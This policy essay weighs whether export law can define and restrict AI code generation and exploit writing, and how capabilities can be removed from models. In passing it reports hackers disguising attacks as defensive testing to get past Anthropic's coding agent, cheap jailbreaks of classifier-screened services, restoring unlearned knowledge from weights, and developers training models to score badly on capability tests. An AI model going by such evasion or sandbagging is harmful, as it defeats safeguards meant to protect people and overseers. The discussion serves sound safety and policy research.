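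Bernstein wrote in his release note for Snuffle, preserved by the software archive Packet Storm, that it "contains no encryption technology" but that he did not know whether it was legal to export. In June 1992 he asked the State Department, and in August it told him he needed a licence. A year later he split the material into five parts, including a mathematical description and two programs, to find out whether the government would control the mathematics too. The department classified all five as defence articles. In June 1995, after Bernstein sued, it wrote that the mathematical description appeared to be uncontrolled.

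The government could hardly have missed Snuffle, because Bernstein's request described the program as a way of making an encryption system. But officials were controlling the half of the cipher that looked harmless while leaving the half that supplied all its strength unrestricted. They also needed three years and a lawsuit to decide whether a mathematical description fell under the controls.

Rivest (1998), in *Chaffing and Winnowing*, showed how to get secrecy from authentication alone. Alice divides her message into packets, numbers them and leaves the contents readable. She adds a tag to each packet, calculated from its contents and a secret key that she shares with Bob. Bob recalculates each tag and discards any packet whose tag is wrong, as ordinary communications software already does. Someone then mixes in false packets with random tags, which Rivest calls chaff. If Alice sends the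 message 10 one bit at a time, the traffic might look like this, with invented tags:

| Packet number | Bit | Tag | What Bob does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 58213 | Discards it, because the tag is wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 90467 | Keeps it |
| 2 | 0 | 31752 | Keeps it |
| 2 | 1 | 76098 | Discards it, because the tag is wrong |

An eavesdropper sees the first three columns, which include both possible values of each bit, but cannot tell which tags are right without the key. With 64-bit tags, a random tag has about one chance in 10^19 of being right.

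Adding chaff takes no key, so Alice's internet provider could do it without telling her. Alice and Bob would then have a secret conversation even though neither had encrypted anything, and the provider would have no key for the police to demand. The police could ask Alice and Bob for their authentication key, but anyone who has that key can forge their messages. Rivest thought it far too dangerous for a government to hold such keys, because authentication also protects the commands that control power systems and air traffic.

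Sending one bit at a time is inefficient because each packet is about 100 bits long, so with chaff Alice uses about 200 bits to send one. Rivest also described an efficient version in which she first scrambles the whole message, without a key, so that nobody can read any of it without every block. Each packet can then carry 1,024 bits, and a long message needs relatively little chaff.

Markoff (1998) reported in the *New York Times* article *New Method To Veil Data Could Upstage Export Policy* that chaffing could get round the export rules. Rivest went further and concluded that attempts to regulate secrecy by regulating encryption must fail. His conclusion seems too strong for export licensing. He accepts that a definition of encryption broad enough to include every method of achieving secrecy would cover chaffing, and officials could have required a licence for a product that combined the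 two steps, as the State Department did for Snuffle. But Snuffle and chaffing do defeat a rule that examines one component at a time. To stop the combination, officials must either control a component with many innocent uses or judge the intent of the person combining the components.

### Intrusion software

Governments met the same problem when they tried to control hacking tools. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, by then 41 countries, agreed to control products connected with "intrusion software". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the first American draft of the rule, sets out the definition. Someone must have specially designed or modified the software to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. It must also do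 at least one of two things:

- extract data from a computer or other networked device, or change data on it;
- change the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The definition of intrusion software excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and software for tracking equipment. Exporters needed a licence for systems specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and for the technology required to develop it, but not for the intrusion software itself.

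The 2015 draft would have required a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS said the draft covered products for penetration testing, in which a security company attacks a client's network, with the client's permission, to find its weaknesses. It also covered unpublished research on software flaws and how to exploit them. An American researcher might therefore have needed a licence to show a German software company how an attacker could exploit its product. BIS would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

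Lawyers objected at once. Export Law Blog (2015) called the Wassenaar definition overbroad on the day BIS published its draft rule, and Steptoe's *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule* warned that the draft might cover a wide range of products and impose a prohibitive burden. BIS had acknowledged in the draft that it did not know what effect the rule would have. It asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research and their ability to protect their own networks.

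BIS never put that draft into force. The Wassenaar members narrowed the controls in 2017, exempting technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. BIS released its next version in October 2021. Mayer Brown's *BIS Announces New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) says it covers tools specially designed to "generate, command and control or deliver" intrusion software. Commanding and controlling intrusion software is narrower than operating or communicating with it, which many ordinary security products do.

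The larger change was a new exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows exports to most destinations without a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Information Security Controls*, 2021). Its main limits are that exporters may not use it for embargoed countries or, with some exceptions, for government customers in a longer list of countries (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception*, 2022). The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar agreement. BIS revised the exception that May in response to public comments (BIS, *Information Security Controls*, 2022). It also added a matching limit on end use to the encryption exception, to close a potential loophole (Mondaq, *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*).

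BIS therefore kept a technical definition but made most licensing decisions depend on the customer and the intended use. That was probably the right choice, since an attacker and a penetration tester can use the same program. But the words "specially designed" leave a gap for AI. A company that trained a small model only to write exploits would probably fall under the control. It is much harder to argue that a general-purpose model was specially designed to write exploits, even if it writes better ones. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 relied on other legal grounds.

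### Defining an AI system by what it does

In January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence for a type of AI software that analyses geospatial images, such as photographs taken by drones. Aitel, in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, quotes the text. The control applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common kind of image-recognition system, for this purpose. The software had to have all four of these features:

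1. It gives the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, in the images.
2. It adjusts the marked examples so that they have a consistent scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on the examples.
4. It uses the trained network to find similar objects in other images, by matching how they are rotated.

Aitel, who founded the security company Immunity, objects that the first three describe almost any project in image recognition. The same code could analyse medical scans without falling under the rule. He argues that a good export control sets a numerical limit, such as a rule that allows chips made with a 15-nanometre process but bans those made with a 7-nanometre one. He also thinks a control on one use becomes less effective as the underlying technology becomes more generally useful.

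The control was also easy to avoid. It covered only programs with all four features, so a developer could escape it by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands. Officials had added details to keep the rule from covering all of image recognition, but a developer could leave out any one of them. A numerical limit, which Aitel prefers, would have avoided this problem, but the history of the 40-bit limit shows that such limits need continual revision.

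China has tried much broader descriptions. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation based on data analysis, along with several speech technologies, to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. Online shops, music services and news sites all recommend things to their users, so the listing covered a large part of the internet industry. This breadth made the listing hard to avoid by changing a product's design, but it also left exporters unable to predict from the text which exports officials would care about. At the time, the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, whose main attraction is its recommendations.

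China's domestic rules for generative AI use social effects to define which services need review. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, explains that the rules regulate public services rather than models. A service needs a security assessment before its release if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Almost any popular chatbot could influence public opinion, so this test suits a government that wants to examine all of them, but it would be a poor model for a rule meant to leave most AI services alone.

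### Counting the computation used in training

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

The same number had appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on large models. The order also tried to define one capability by its training data, setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This could work for a specialised biology model, but a similar threshold for models trained mainly on code would miss a general-purpose model trained on a great deal of code along with other data.

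Khlaaf and colleagues argue that thresholds of this kind wrongly treat the amount of computing as a measure of what a model can do. They cite evidence that developers can reproduce a large model's abilities with far less computing. They also point out that a threshold of 10^26 operations, though meant to deal with dangerous models, would have covered almost no model available in 2024.

The computing threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model as good as one that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025 would need only about an eighth as many two years later, and would escape the rule. Cheaper chips also let more companies train models above the threshold, including models that are no longer unusually capable. Officials would have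 to lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous models, even though they would need to raise it to exclude ordinary ones.

A threshold on training compute would not have singled out one capability, however well the number was chosen. A model above the threshold may be good at hacking, translation or both.

### Testing for the capability itself

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 takes a more direct approach by using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the NSA designates which models qualify, according to Hogue-Spears. The result affects only the voluntary review, but a test of this kind could support a binding rule. It also avoids the main weakness of counting operations, because a good test would identify an efficient small model that can break into computers.

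The difficulty is choosing the test and the pass mark. Woodward and Rogoyski report on a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by British and American government testers. One benchmark measured how well models could exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, a program that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code the attacker chooses, while the best closed models did so on about 20 flaws. In another test, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. A rule based on fully exploiting V8 would therefore exempt Kimi K3, but one based on completing the network attack even once would cover it.

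Officials also have to decide whether to test the underlying model or the product. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should score about the same under that method because they share an underlying model, but they should score very differently when tested as customers use them, at least until someone finds a jailbreak.

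A fixed pass mark would soon be out of date too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that within eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it. If officials had set the pass mark at a quarter of the steps, the best public models would have fallen well short of it at the start of that period and passed it by the end.

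Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to do badly on the questions, or to do well on them for publicity. But it also means that an AI company has to finish training an expensive model before it can ask the NSA whether the model has the restricted capability. A software company in 1996 could check its key length before deciding what to build.

### A one-sentence ban on code generation

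Code generation has no established legal definition, so it is useful to write one and try it on awkward cases. A reasonable first draft might be:

> No one may, without a licence, give a foreign person access to an AI system that produces working source code from a description, an example or existing code.

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant for a spreadsheet formula that adds up March sales. The formula is an instruction that a computer carries out, so the draft probably covers it, along with the AI assistants in ordinary office software. The government could exempt formulas, but Excel lets users define functions that call themselves, so its formulas can in principle express any computation. Few people would choose to write a large program in formulas, but more might if that were the only legal way to have AI write one.

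Many business products translate a user's question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, without showing the user any code. For example, a manager might ask which customers have not paid for sixty days. The government could write a fairly precise exemption for queries that read data without changing it, and software could check whether a query qualified. But the exemption would also cover a query an intruder uses to steal a customer list, because stealing the list only requires reading it.

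Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check each step. Lean is also a programming language, so a proof written in it is source code. A ban on AI programming with no exemption for proofs would stop foreign mathematicians from using AI to check their work, which nobody proposing the ban is likely to want. But an exemption would be hard to confine to mathematics, because a programmer can write a program in Lean together with a proof that it works correctly. For example, the statement that a sorting program always puts a list in the right order is a mathematical theorem.

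The draft does not cover pseudocode, an outline of a program in structured English. No computer can run it directly, so it is not working source code. A user could get detailed pseudocode from a restricted model and have a small open-weight model on a laptop turn it into Python. This repeats the trick of Snuffle, since the part that requires all the skill is legal and an easily available tool does the rest. Extending the ban to pseudocode would also ban many exact instructions for people, such as the steps for calculating a tax bill.

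The hardest case is probably an agent that writes code only to finish another task. Suppose a customer uploads sales figures and asks for a chart. The agent writes a short program, runs it, deletes it and returns the chart. The draft covers this because the system has produced code, even though the customer never sees it. Applied consistently, the draft would rule out a large share of what AI agents do.

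The government could allow the chart by replacing "produces" with "supplies to the user". But the customer could then ask the agent for the result every time instead of asking once for a program, and would lose little. For hacking, this version of the rule would be worse than useless, because it would allow an agent to break into a server and report what it found, as long as it did not give the user its code.

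Export law can already control individual answers rather than systems. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the legal definitions of controlled technical information depend on its content, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons and other defence articles. With help from an expert on the arms-export rules, it judged that each model gave information that would probably need a licence in at least one category. Nobody built the items to check whether the answers were right.

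Just Security argues that companies cannot reliably apply export controls to a model's answers while a user waits. An expert may need hours to classify technical information, and the result can depend on the user's nationality and on whether someone has already published the information. Source code is much easier to recognise than controlled missile data, so a ban on code would be simpler to apply in most conversations. The ban would still have to either cover or exempt published code. Stopping a model from sending abroad a sorting program that anyone can download achieves nothing, but to exempt such programs, the provider would have to search for a match before answering.

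If the law borrowed the phrase "specially designed" from the intrusion-software rule, the ban would cover only dedicated coding products, and customers would switch to general-purpose models that write code just as well. A threshold score on a programming benchmark would bring those models under the ban. But every leading general-purpose model would meet that threshold, so the licence requirement would also apply to people who wanted a model for letters and translations, unless its developer could remove its programming ability.

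A rule against developing exploits would handle the same cases better. Formulas, payment queries, proofs and sales charts are not normally exploits, so the rule would not affect most users. It would be harder to apply to security testing. Defenders routinely test repairs with scripts like the ones Amazon's researchers made with Fable 5's help, and a script that proves a system is still vulnerable can also be a working attack on it.

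## Whether one capability can be taken out of a general model

A developer could obey a rule against exporting AI that writes exploits by exporting a model that cannot write them, but no one knows how to make one. Software companies in the 1990s could do the equivalent with encryption because it was a separate component. Microsoft, for example, kept the encryption in Windows NT 4 in a module that American customers could swap for a stronger one. But a language model uses largely the same weights, or parameters, for everything it does, so it has no separate component for writing exploits or for programming.

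Developers have four main ways to restrict a single capability. They can leave the relevant text out of the training data, make the finished model unlearn the subject, train it to refuse certain requests, or screen the requests users send to the service.

### Filtering dangerous biology from the training data

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. If that text leaves out a subject, the model should learn little about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. The researchers trained several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. The models differed in what had been filtered out of their training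 text.

The filter had up to three steps:

1. An existing AI model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents had too few of them to matter and went straight into the training data.
3. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the other 8% and picked out the ones to remove.

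The strictest version skipped the third step and discarded everything the search had flagged. Even with the third step, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The result was hard to measure because models can answer some questions on the standard test, WMDP-Bio, without knowing the subject. The test asks questions about subjects such as virology, each with four possible answers. Guessing should score 25%, but the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test that presented each answer separately, so that a model could not compare them. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

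Filtering was also harder to undo than treatments applied after training. People who have a model's weights can restore removed knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues found that this took more than ten times as much effort with their filtered models. None of the models withstood every attack the researchers tried.

The filtered models still answered well when the researchers supplied the summary of a scientific paper along with a question about it. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason about them, so a model with a search tool could look up some of what it lacked. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model. They also suggest that the provider of a hosted model could train it without the sensitive material and connect it to a library of that material only for trusted users. A jailbreak of the public version could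 then expose much less.

These were small models by current standards, and the researchers stopped training the unfiltered one once it could answer half the questions on the standard test. The tests also covered only factual knowledge, not whether anyone could do the laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering succeeded because the knowledge was precise and came from a small share of the documents. Other researchers had less success filtering out toxic language, which doesn't depend on knowing particular facts, and some of their models became easier to trick.

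### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A web page about growing vegetables in water might mention *E. coli* in one sentence. A developer who filters documents must keep or drop the whole page, but one who filters tokens can hide only that sentence. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which models of this size are too weak to show.

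They expressed the result as a compute slowdown, which is the computing used to train a filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed documents and more than 7,000 when they removed tokens.

The token-filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, and one model answered a health question with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall noticeably. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 1,500 times as many as the largest model tested.

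Rathi and Radford explain the advantage of token filtering with an older case. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English web pages. Some of those pages quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model learned basic French from them. Source code would pose the same problem on a larger scale, because people put short pieces of it in manuals, textbooks and forum answers. A developer who removed only the obvious collections of programs would leave much of this code in the training data.

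*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attempt to make a subject removable from a model. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia so that biology articles changed mainly one designated group of parameters, which a developer could then remove. Unlabelled biology articles also affected mainly that group, so the method tolerated some labelling mistakes. It gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping everything else than either of two ordinary filters, one that dropped only biology articles and one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

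Of these methods, this one comes closest to the separate encryption module of the 1990s. But the developer has to choose the subject before training and identify which articles belong to it. Sorting the articles is fairly easy for biology in an encyclopedia, and harder for exploit writing, which draws on knowledge of operating systems, memory and ordinary programming.

### Unlearning after training

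Filtering is of no use to a developer who has already trained a model, unless the developer is willing to train it again. Unlearning methods change the finished model instead. The crudest of them reverses ordinary training, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Better versions also protect everything else. If F is the model's prediction error on the unwanted text and K its error on text the developer wants to keep, the developer adjusts the parameters to make this as small as possible:

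K − λF

The number λ sets how strongly to suppress the unwanted subject. F can grow without limit, so if λ is large, ruining the whole model may reduce the total more than removing only that subject would.

*AGT^AO* (2026) gives examples of what a model writes after being damaged by unlearning. The researchers used several unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hacking from a small open model, then asked it a harmless question about fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it unusual inputs. The right answer was that a white-box fuzzer, which can see the source code, is best at reaching every line. After one crude method, the model answered "Fuzzer box white black code". This model would have passed a test that counted only wrong answers about hacking. With *AGT^AO*'s own method, the model stayed fluent and still answered the question correctly.

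Other recent methods also do less damage. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) trained a model to do badly on questions about offensive security and well on questions about general computing. Its scores on the offensive questions fell greatly, while the rest changed little. But the questions had known answers. An AI agent that writes an exploit can run its code, read the error message and try again, so it may work out something it could not have answered from memory. A low score on these questions therefore doesn't establish that the agent would fail to write an exploit.

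*UNBIND* (2026) tries to stop code-writing models from reproducing particular programs that they memorised in training, which is a narrower goal than stopping them from writing exploits. The computations that reproduce one program also help to write others, so stronger suppression can make the model worse at writing correct code in general. Researchers have to test whether the model can still write correct code as well as whether it still reproduces the memorised program, because a model that has lost much of its programming ability will also stop reproducing the program. Removing the ability to write a whole class of programs is likely to do more damage than removing one program.

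Unlearning also tends to be easy to reverse. When Rathi and Radford compared it with filtering, a model that had unlearned medicine regained it with about a thirteenth of the text that their most thoroughly filtered model needed. They conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed open-weight models that would be so hard to adapt to one harmful task that a bad actor would do better to start from scratch. In a small experiment, the researchers largely stopped a language model from learning to identify people's gender without making it worse at identifying their profession, though both are narrow classification tasks. Two years later, O'Brien and colleagues found that existing methods for protecting open weights still failed quickly.

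### Training the model to refuse

Developers can also train a model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals, or reward it for refusing. This removes none of the ability. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such training usually leaves abilities in place under a thin wrapper. The advantage is that the model can still help someone whose request looks legitimate, but people can disguise harmful requests, as the hackers did when they told Anthropic's coding agent that their attacks were defensive testing.

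A model may also fail to refuse requests that a government would expect it to refuse. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

To measure refusal training, researchers need to count both the harmful requests a model refuses and the harmless ones it answers. Rathi and Radford trained their medical models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

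Filtering and refusal can reinforce each other, because a model that has never learned a subject can apparently still recognise it well enough to decline. But the filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without security material might have similar trouble telling an attack from a repair, which is the most important distinction for a general-purpose coding model.

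### Screening and rerouting requests

A company that hosts a model can leave all the model's abilities in place and control what reaches the user. Fable 5 works this way, with classifiers that reroute suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. If a classifier flags a programmer's request by mistake, the programmer gets a worse answer instead of none, so Anthropic can reroute more requests than it could if each flagged request ended the conversation.

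Rerouting a request to a weaker model withholds only the difference in capability between the two models. For a request that Opus 4.8 can handle as well as Fable 5, such as identifying the flaws in Amazon's report, the user loses almost nothing. Rerouting withholds less as the weaker model improves, unless the provider keeps an old model in service for rerouted requests.

Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for its newer classifier covers only the technique Amazon reported and leaves out wrongly blocked work. Wrong blocks can easily outnumber right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million coding requests and 1,000 of them would help an attack. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would produce:

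| Rate of wrong blocks | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |

Even at the lower rate, half the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. Most of these mistaken blocks would fall on people who write security-related code, because their work looks most like an attack.

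A provider can change its screening in an afternoon, which is an advantage over the other three methods. But screening fails in the same way as refusal training, and Rathi and Radford note that people have found jailbreaks that take few resources for services that use classifiers. Screening offers almost no protection for open-weight models.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of the filtering experiments used small models and largely factual subjects. In October 2026, Moonshot AI provided a test involving a very large model and a skill. It was preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more training. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this extra training increased.

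*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did next. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general text it used for the middle stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

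Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of two other models.

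| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival Chinese open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The full version gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3. Removing the security material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The other five-sixths came with training that Moonshot considered general.

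The removals look somewhat more effective when measured by the share of tasks the model failed, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts per task also hides part of the difference. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on one attempt would solve a share 1 − (1 − p)³ of tasks within three. Scores of 90.5% and 81% would then correspond to single-attempt rates of about 54% and 43%. This is only a rough guide, because real tasks vary in difficulty. But an attacker who has downloaded the weights can try as often as they like, so the three-attempt scores are probably closer to what matters.

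The hint and the source code made the task easier, and Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, so the 81 percent score does not mean that the model can break into four-fifths of all software. Kimi K3 solved a third of these tasks, yet it had failed to use any of the V8 flaws in the British and American government test to run code of its choosing. Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more informative than either score alone, because both took the same test.

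### How much of exploit writing is ordinary programming

Moonshot's result suggests that writing an exploit consists mostly of things a good programmer already does. The programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input, write a small program to check, see what went wrong and try again. Debugging requires the same steps, and Moonshot kept all the material that teaches them.

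Its examples of ordinary work support the same conclusion. In one long internal run, K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human on top of an existing model of the body. Maier reports that in the process it found and corrected 36 errors in how the simulation calculated the leverage of the shoulder muscles. This involved searching a large technical system for mistakes that other people had missed, though nobody would call it hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a more alarming result of the same kind of ability. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own.

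But Moonshot's experiment does not show how much of the skill is general. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so it filtered only the later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot may also have missed some security material, and a model can learn a good deal from scattered fragments, as GPT-2 did with French. A company that trained a new model with no security material at all might reduce the skill further, but at much greater expense.

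Maier's summary that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose is also slightly overstated. Moonshot may not have been trying to build a hacking model, but it had included security tasks in the training, which gave the model relevant practice.

Some evidence suggests that specialised training data matters. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI models did much worse in the parts of a simulated attack for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering. If general programming ability were enough, the models should have done better. Writing exploits probably requires both general programming ability and specialised data, and a developer can remove the data more easily than the ability. As models become better at programming, they may need less specialised data.

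K3.1 Pro was still strong at coding after the removals. Maier and Constantin report that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for Kimi K3. These scores are for the released model, so they do not show whether the removals made it worse at coding.

Moonshot said that it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the most capable hacking AI anywhere, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not promise to make the model harmless, so a modest cut in hacking ability could be enough to meet its aim. A government that wanted to keep exploit writing away from foreigners would gain much less from such a cut, particularly since DeepSeek's open model scored higher on the same test.

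### Facts, exploits and code

Of the three targets, a narrow body of facts is the easiest to remove. The sensitive biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed was concentrated in at most 8% of the pretraining documents, and removing it did not measurably harm the model's general abilities. A developer who filters the data from the start can use modest resources to produce a model that lacks this knowledge, even after a fair amount of effort to undo the filtering. The main limitation is that the developer cannot prevent somebody from supplying the facts later.

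Removing specialised material on exploit writing from the training data weakens the skill but does not reduce it to a low level. This could cause problems for rules that treat hacking as a separate product. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that help find software flaws. If Moonshot's result is typical, a company could not free a strong coding model from such rules just by filtering its training data. It would have to either keep the weights on its own servers and screen requests, which would wrongly block some of them, or export a model that is worse at programming.

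Code generation as a whole is harder to separate, because a model uses it to do other work. K3.1 Pro scored 92.7% on a test of reconstructing three-dimensional objects from pictures, which it does by writing code for design software. AI agents also write small programs to finish other tasks, such as drawing a sales chart. A developer could try to remove all code before training, including the fragments in textbooks and forum answers, but the model would then lose much of its ability to do this other work. It might also reason less well about mathematics and other formal subjects, just as biology scores slipped when Rathi and Radford removed medicine.

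A provider that hosts its model could block code at the service with less work, since code is fairly easy to recognise. But Fable 5's method would need a weaker model to take over the blocked requests, and every model good enough to serve as a substitute also writes code. If the provider refused those requests outright or gave the substitute the same restriction, the programmer would get nothing.

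## Whether a border can be enforced on code and online services

A government that cannot have a capability removed from a model can try to keep the whole model from foreigners. The encryption controls relied on a similar border, but software leaked across it from the start, and by 2000 American courts had begun to doubt that the government could lawfully apply the controls to published source code. A provider can keep a hosted model inside a border more easily than anyone could keep a program there, but the law on hosted models is less settled.

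### How PGP left the country

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away the first version of PGP in June 1991. He hurried because a bill in the Senate called on makers of communications equipment to let the government read messages when it had legal authority. An acquaintance, Kelly Goen, drove around the San Francisco Bay Area with a laptop and uploaded copies to American bulletin boards from pay phones. Another copy went onto Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, in a message tagged "US only". The tag was only advisory, though Zimmermann later wrote that he had thought it controlled where the network sent the message. People abroad had the program within days.

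Customs investigators first questioned Zimmermann in early 1993, and federal prosecutors in California took the matter to a grand jury. But Zimmermann had not sent the program abroad himself, and no court had decided whether putting software on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charging him or giving a reason. The investigation probably still made other American programmers more cautious.

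The Commerce Department filled the gap in December 1996 with rules that treated posting encryption software online as an export unless the site took precautions. The site had to check that the downloading computer had an American or Canadian address, warn the user about export law, and make the user acknowledge the warning. A foreigner with an account on an American university's computer could have passed these checks. But a small website could carry them out, since it had to check only the computer's location and not the user's nationality.

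By then PGP had also left the country in printed form. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book, which export law did not restrict. Zimmermann's company did the same in 1997 with version 5.0, which filled more than 6,000 pages. More than 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors, then released a foreign edition made without any illegal export.

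Nobody will export a large AI model by printing its weights in books. Even at one printed character per parameter and 5,000 characters per page, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 560 million pages. Weights have to travel electronically or on a physical drive, so a government could restrict them without restricting books. Such a restriction helps only while the developer keeps the weights private.

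### A legal book and an illegal disk

Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, set out to test the distinction between code on paper and code on disk. In early 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several strong ciphers. The department said the book was in the public domain and not subject to its controls. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department said he needed a licence because the disk held each program in a separate file, ready to compile.

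Karn meant the result to look absurd, and it did, because anyone abroad could type in the code or scan it. But it had some logic, since the government was mostly worried about encryption becoming common, and few people would type in a cipher by hand.

Karn sued and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey assumed that the code on the disk could be protected speech, but held that the government was regulating it for what it could do on a computer, regardless of the ideas it expressed. He declined to review officials' judgment on whether the disk endangered national security. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because authority over encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, and the looser rules of 2000 then made it moot. The Commerce Department had kept the distinction between printed and electronic code in its 1996 rules. It did not control printed source code, but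 reserved the option of controlling print that a scanner could easily read.

### Bernstein, Junger and source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, the author of Snuffle, had more success in a different court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the State Department's licensing of it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules.

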